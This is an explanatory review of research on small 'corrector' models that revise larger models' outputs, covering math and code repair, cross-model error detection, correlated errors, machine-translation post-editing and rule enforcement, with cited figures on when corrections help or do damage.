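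Unfamiliar drafts don't always lower the repair rate, though. The corrector repaired a slightly larger share of GPT-3's wrong drafts than of GPT-Neo's (62% against 57% on Multitask, and 19% against 17% on GSM), although it had not been trained on any GPT-3 drafts. This is probably because GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, failed on some problems that were easy for a fine-tuned model.

None of these scores includes damage, because they all depend on the oracle gate. Welleck and colleagues didn't report damage rates for the large generators, so to estimate the effect of removing the gate, we assume that the corrector spoils GPT-3 Instruct's right drafts as often as it spoiled GPT-Neo's, which was 9.6% of the time on Multitask and 35% on GSM. Correcting every draft would then lower accuracy by about 2 points on Multitask and 4.5 on GSM.

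The Multitask projection is too uncertain to show whether the corrector would help or hurt. The corrector would break even at a damage rate of 7.1%, which is within the sampling error of the 9.6% figure. On GSM it would break even at 22%, below the 26% at the low end of the plausible range for the small generator. But the true rate for GPT-3 Instruct could differ from GPT-Neo's for reasons other than chance. The corrector might leave cleaner programs unchanged more often, or it might spoil more programs because GPT-3 Instruct solves problems that are too hard for the corrector.

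### Better models make errors that are harder to detect

A corrector that doesn't detect an error in a draft is unlikely to change it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models detect one another's errors. It tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model solved the problems and then judged solutions from all 15 models without seeing the right answers.

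The judges accepted most correct solutions, whichever model had written them, but how often they rejected wrong ones depended heavily on the generator. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, so a shared weakness may explain part of that drop. However, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger.

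Strong generators fail mainly on hard problems, which could make their errors look harder to detect than they are. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. They also found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and how likely judges were to reject a wrong solution. Strong generators' errors therefore seem to be harder to detect in themselves. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong.

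If a corrector changes only the drafts in which it detects an error, its repair rate can't exceed its detection rate. With a detection rate of 17% and a generator that is right 90% of the time, running it on every draft can help only if the damage rate is below 1.9%.

Judges were more likely to reject correct solutions to harder problems, partly because they often worked out their own answer for comparison and were more likely to get it wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of their rejections of correct solutions to hard problems. A corrector that works the same way would do more damage as its generator began to solve harder problems, so the projected losses for GPT-3 Instruct would be too small. However, when the problems were the same, judges were slightly better at recognizing correct solutions from stronger generators.

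Zhou and colleagues also used the judges to filter solutions. Filtering with GPT-4o raised accuracy most for generators of low to medium strength. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and 2.5 points afterwards. With strong generators, a 7B judge did almost as well as GPT-4o because neither helped much. A larger judge therefore wouldn't necessarily restore the gain.

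None of these judges was specifically trained to find errors. Wu and Raghunathan's results suggest that such training would raise the detection rates, though their smallest verifier gained little from it on hard mathematics.

### Whether a small model shares more errors with a better one

A small model is especially unlikely to correct a mistake that it would have made itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. In a collection of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. The chance rate was lower in the larger collection because most of its questions had ten options.

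Any measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy, because two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is 0.653. If the real models choose the same option on 75% of the questions, κ is about 0.28. (Goel and colleagues use the probability that each model gives to every option, so that near-ties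 count as partial agreement.)

They applied this measure to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Hard questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes than easy ones, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

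This doesn't quite answer the question for a small corrector, which stays weak while its generator improves. *Correlated Errors* offers some evidence on such unequal pairs, because its statistical model estimates how the effect of one model's accuracy on shared wrong answers depends on the other's accuracy. The figures below, calculated from its coefficients, show how much more often two models choose the same wrong answer when one model's accuracy rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between models.

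| Accuracy of the other model | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | +8.1 points | +3.7 points |
| Average | +5.5 points | +1.4 points |
| One standard deviation below average | +2.9 points | −0.9 points |

When the other model is weak, the increase is small in one collection and absent in the other, so models seem to converge mainly when both are accurate. A better generator doesn't necessarily share many more errors with a small corrector, but if the user also switches to a more accurate corrector, shared errors may reduce the benefit. The calculation assumes linear effects, and no model in either collection was a trained corrector.

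A weak model can also mistake the generator's right answers for errors. In a test in *Correlated Errors*, each judge used its own answers as the answer key. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because whenever a judge was wrong, it marked the right answer as a mistake. A corrector that trusts its own solution over the draft would damage correct drafts in the same way.

Goel and colleagues found that a small model can still contain knowledge that a larger one lacks. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on a task, used them to label examples, and trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on those labels. Across 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. They improved more when their original mistakes were less similar to the small model's (r = −0.85 between similarity and improvement, or −0.35 after adjusting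 for the accuracy gap).

To test whether the small models had supplied any new knowledge, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the true answers. On test questions that these versions got wrong but the small model got right, the larger models trained on the small model's labels were right 42.2% of the time. This is only indirect evidence for correctors, because the small models were between a ninth and about a third of the larger ones' size, and they taught the larger models instead of correcting their answers.

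### The record from machine translation

Machine translation has the longest record of how correctors perform as generators improve. Researchers in that field call a corrector an automatic post-editor, and the idea dates back to 1994. They often measure quality by translation edit rate (TER), the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn a translation into the reference, so a lower score is better.

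Older statistical systems translated phrase by phrase, and neural networks replaced them in the late 2010s. The 2018 post-editing competition at WMT, a yearly machine-translation conference, tested correctors on drafts from both kinds of system. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee et al., 2018) reports that the best entries lowered TER by 6.24 points on phrase-based drafts but by only 0.38 on neural ones. The neural drafts were better to begin with, but the entrants also had less training data for them, so the smaller gain can't be attributed entirely to the better generator.

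Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*, suspected that post-editing was doing little for neural translation mainly because of a shortage of data. After the 2018 competition results, one team had suggested that post-editing might no longer help strong neural systems working on familiar material. The 2019 winner for English to German improved only marginally on the drafts it corrected. The competitions offered at most about 15,000 human corrections of neural English–German translations. Chollampatt and colleagues collected 161,000 from a video streaming service, where volunteers had corrected machine-translated subtitles, and trained on 141,000.

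The generator was a system built for subtitles that beat Google Translate by almost six BLEU points on a separate test. The post-editor, which had 262 million parameters and started from a pretrained language model, lowered TER from 28.06 to 23.72. That was more than ten times the best 2018 improvement on neural drafts, though on different text. A network of similar size without pretraining lowered TER by about two points but also slightly lowered BLEU.

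Five translators also scored how well the translations kept the meaning, from 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.4, the automatically post-edited versions 3.9 and the volunteers' corrections 4.3. The translators saw only sentences that the post-editor had changed substantially, which made up 28% of the test set, so the average improvement over all sentences would be smaller.

More data can therefore restore a gain that seemed to have disappeared. But Chollampatt and colleagues treated the translation system as a black box, so they did not compare post-editing with retraining the system on the same corrections. They also don't give the system's size. The post-editor was very sensitive to the type of text, and subtitle corrections helped with other material only when carefully mixed with examples of that material.

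In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine large language models translate literary texts and then revise their own translations. Another model scored the results from 0 to 100 based on the number and severity of errors. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, GPT-5.2 gained 2.0 points from a starting score of 90.0, and Qwen2.5-72B gained 7.0 from 72.7. These gains closed 20% and 26% of the gap to a perfect score, so the difference in points came mostly from how much each model had left to fix. Qwen2.5-14B had the most to fix of the three, starting at 64.8, but it gained only 2.8 points, or 8% of the gap.

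In these tests, the reviser was always as strong as the translator. Tan and colleagues also varied the strength of the two models separately. They found that the reviser's strength sets a ceiling on the final quality, while the draft limits how far the result can move. They conclude that a reviser pulls a translation towards its own way of writing instead of finding and repairing individual errors. If so, a small reviser could make a much larger model's draft worse. But these revisers were only prompted and lacked the training that teaches a corrector to copy.

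Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, tested editors of different strengths on the same English–Korean draft translations. The drafts scored 0.84 on COMET, a learned quality measure that compares a translation with a reference. GPT-4o raised this to 0.89 and GPT-4o-mini to 0.86, while Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA3-8B both lowered it to 0.81. These editors also worked from a prompt, and LLaMA3-8B doesn't officially support Korean. When the editors could see the whole document, the scores for the two open models fell further, to 0.65 and 0.60.

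Small editors can also fail by changing too little. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) compares two small post-editors for English–Sinhala, a language pair with little training data. One, a Gemma model, copied 71.5% of the drafts unchanged and exactly matched the human correction in 4.0% of cases. The other, NLLB-600M, a translation model with 600 million parameters, copied only 48.0% but matched the human correction in just 2.5% of cases, and its changes worsened TER by 5.8 points. An exact match is a strict standard, since a sentence usually has several good translations. Still, the comparison shows that making a corrector edit more won't help if it can't identify which words need changing.

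### When the gain need not shrink

Making generators more capable overall doesn't stop them from breaking rules they were never trained to follow. In Welleck and colleagues' experiment, the corrector lowered the toxicity score more for GPT-3 Instruct than for GPT-3, although GPT-3 Instruct was the more capable model.

A corrector that enforces a rule helps only until someone trains the generator to follow the same rule. For example, Ji and colleagues' 7B corrector barely changed the harmlessness of Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had extensive safety training. A corrector should be more likely to keep helping with rules that the generator's developer is unlikely to know about, such as a company's current terminology. But a better generator may follow such a rule when the prompt states it, so stating the rule in the prompt is the first thing to try.

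The gain can also persist if the corrector has evidence that the generator didn't see. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) corrected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations of shopping text. Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors in each draft, and another model, the editor, made only the changes on that list. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 could also see similar sentences with good translations, retrieved from the company's records. The table shows how much this evidence added to the gain in COMET (on a scale of 0 to 100) when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the editor.

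| Translation | Draft | Gain without retrieved examples | Gain with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 86.39 | +0.18 | +3.54 |
| English to Chinese | 87.76 | +1.10 | +3.04 |

For German, almost all of the gain depended on the retrieved examples. The main results don't show how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have translated with the same examples in its own prompt. If the generator can use the evidence directly, a corrector may add little. A corrector is more likely to help when the evidence arrives after the draft, as test results do for a program, or when the generator isn't allowed access to it.

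Wang and Wu also tried a 4-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3 4B, as the editor. With the retrieved examples, it raised COMET by 1.90 points for German and 3.32 for Chinese, the largest gain for Chinese among the seven editors. A second measure, which doesn't use a reference translation, fell by 0.23 and 1.78 points, so the improvement is uncertain. Gemma also relied on Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than the generator, to find the errors and suggest fixes.

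Of the experiments described here, this one is the closest to a small corrector correcting a frontier model's output, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Gemma was prompted rather than trained to make corrections. None of the experiments pairs a small trained corrector with one of the strongest generators of 2026. To improve such a generator's output, the corrector would need a damage rate well below those in the 2022 arithmetic tests, or evidence or rules that the generator doesn't have.
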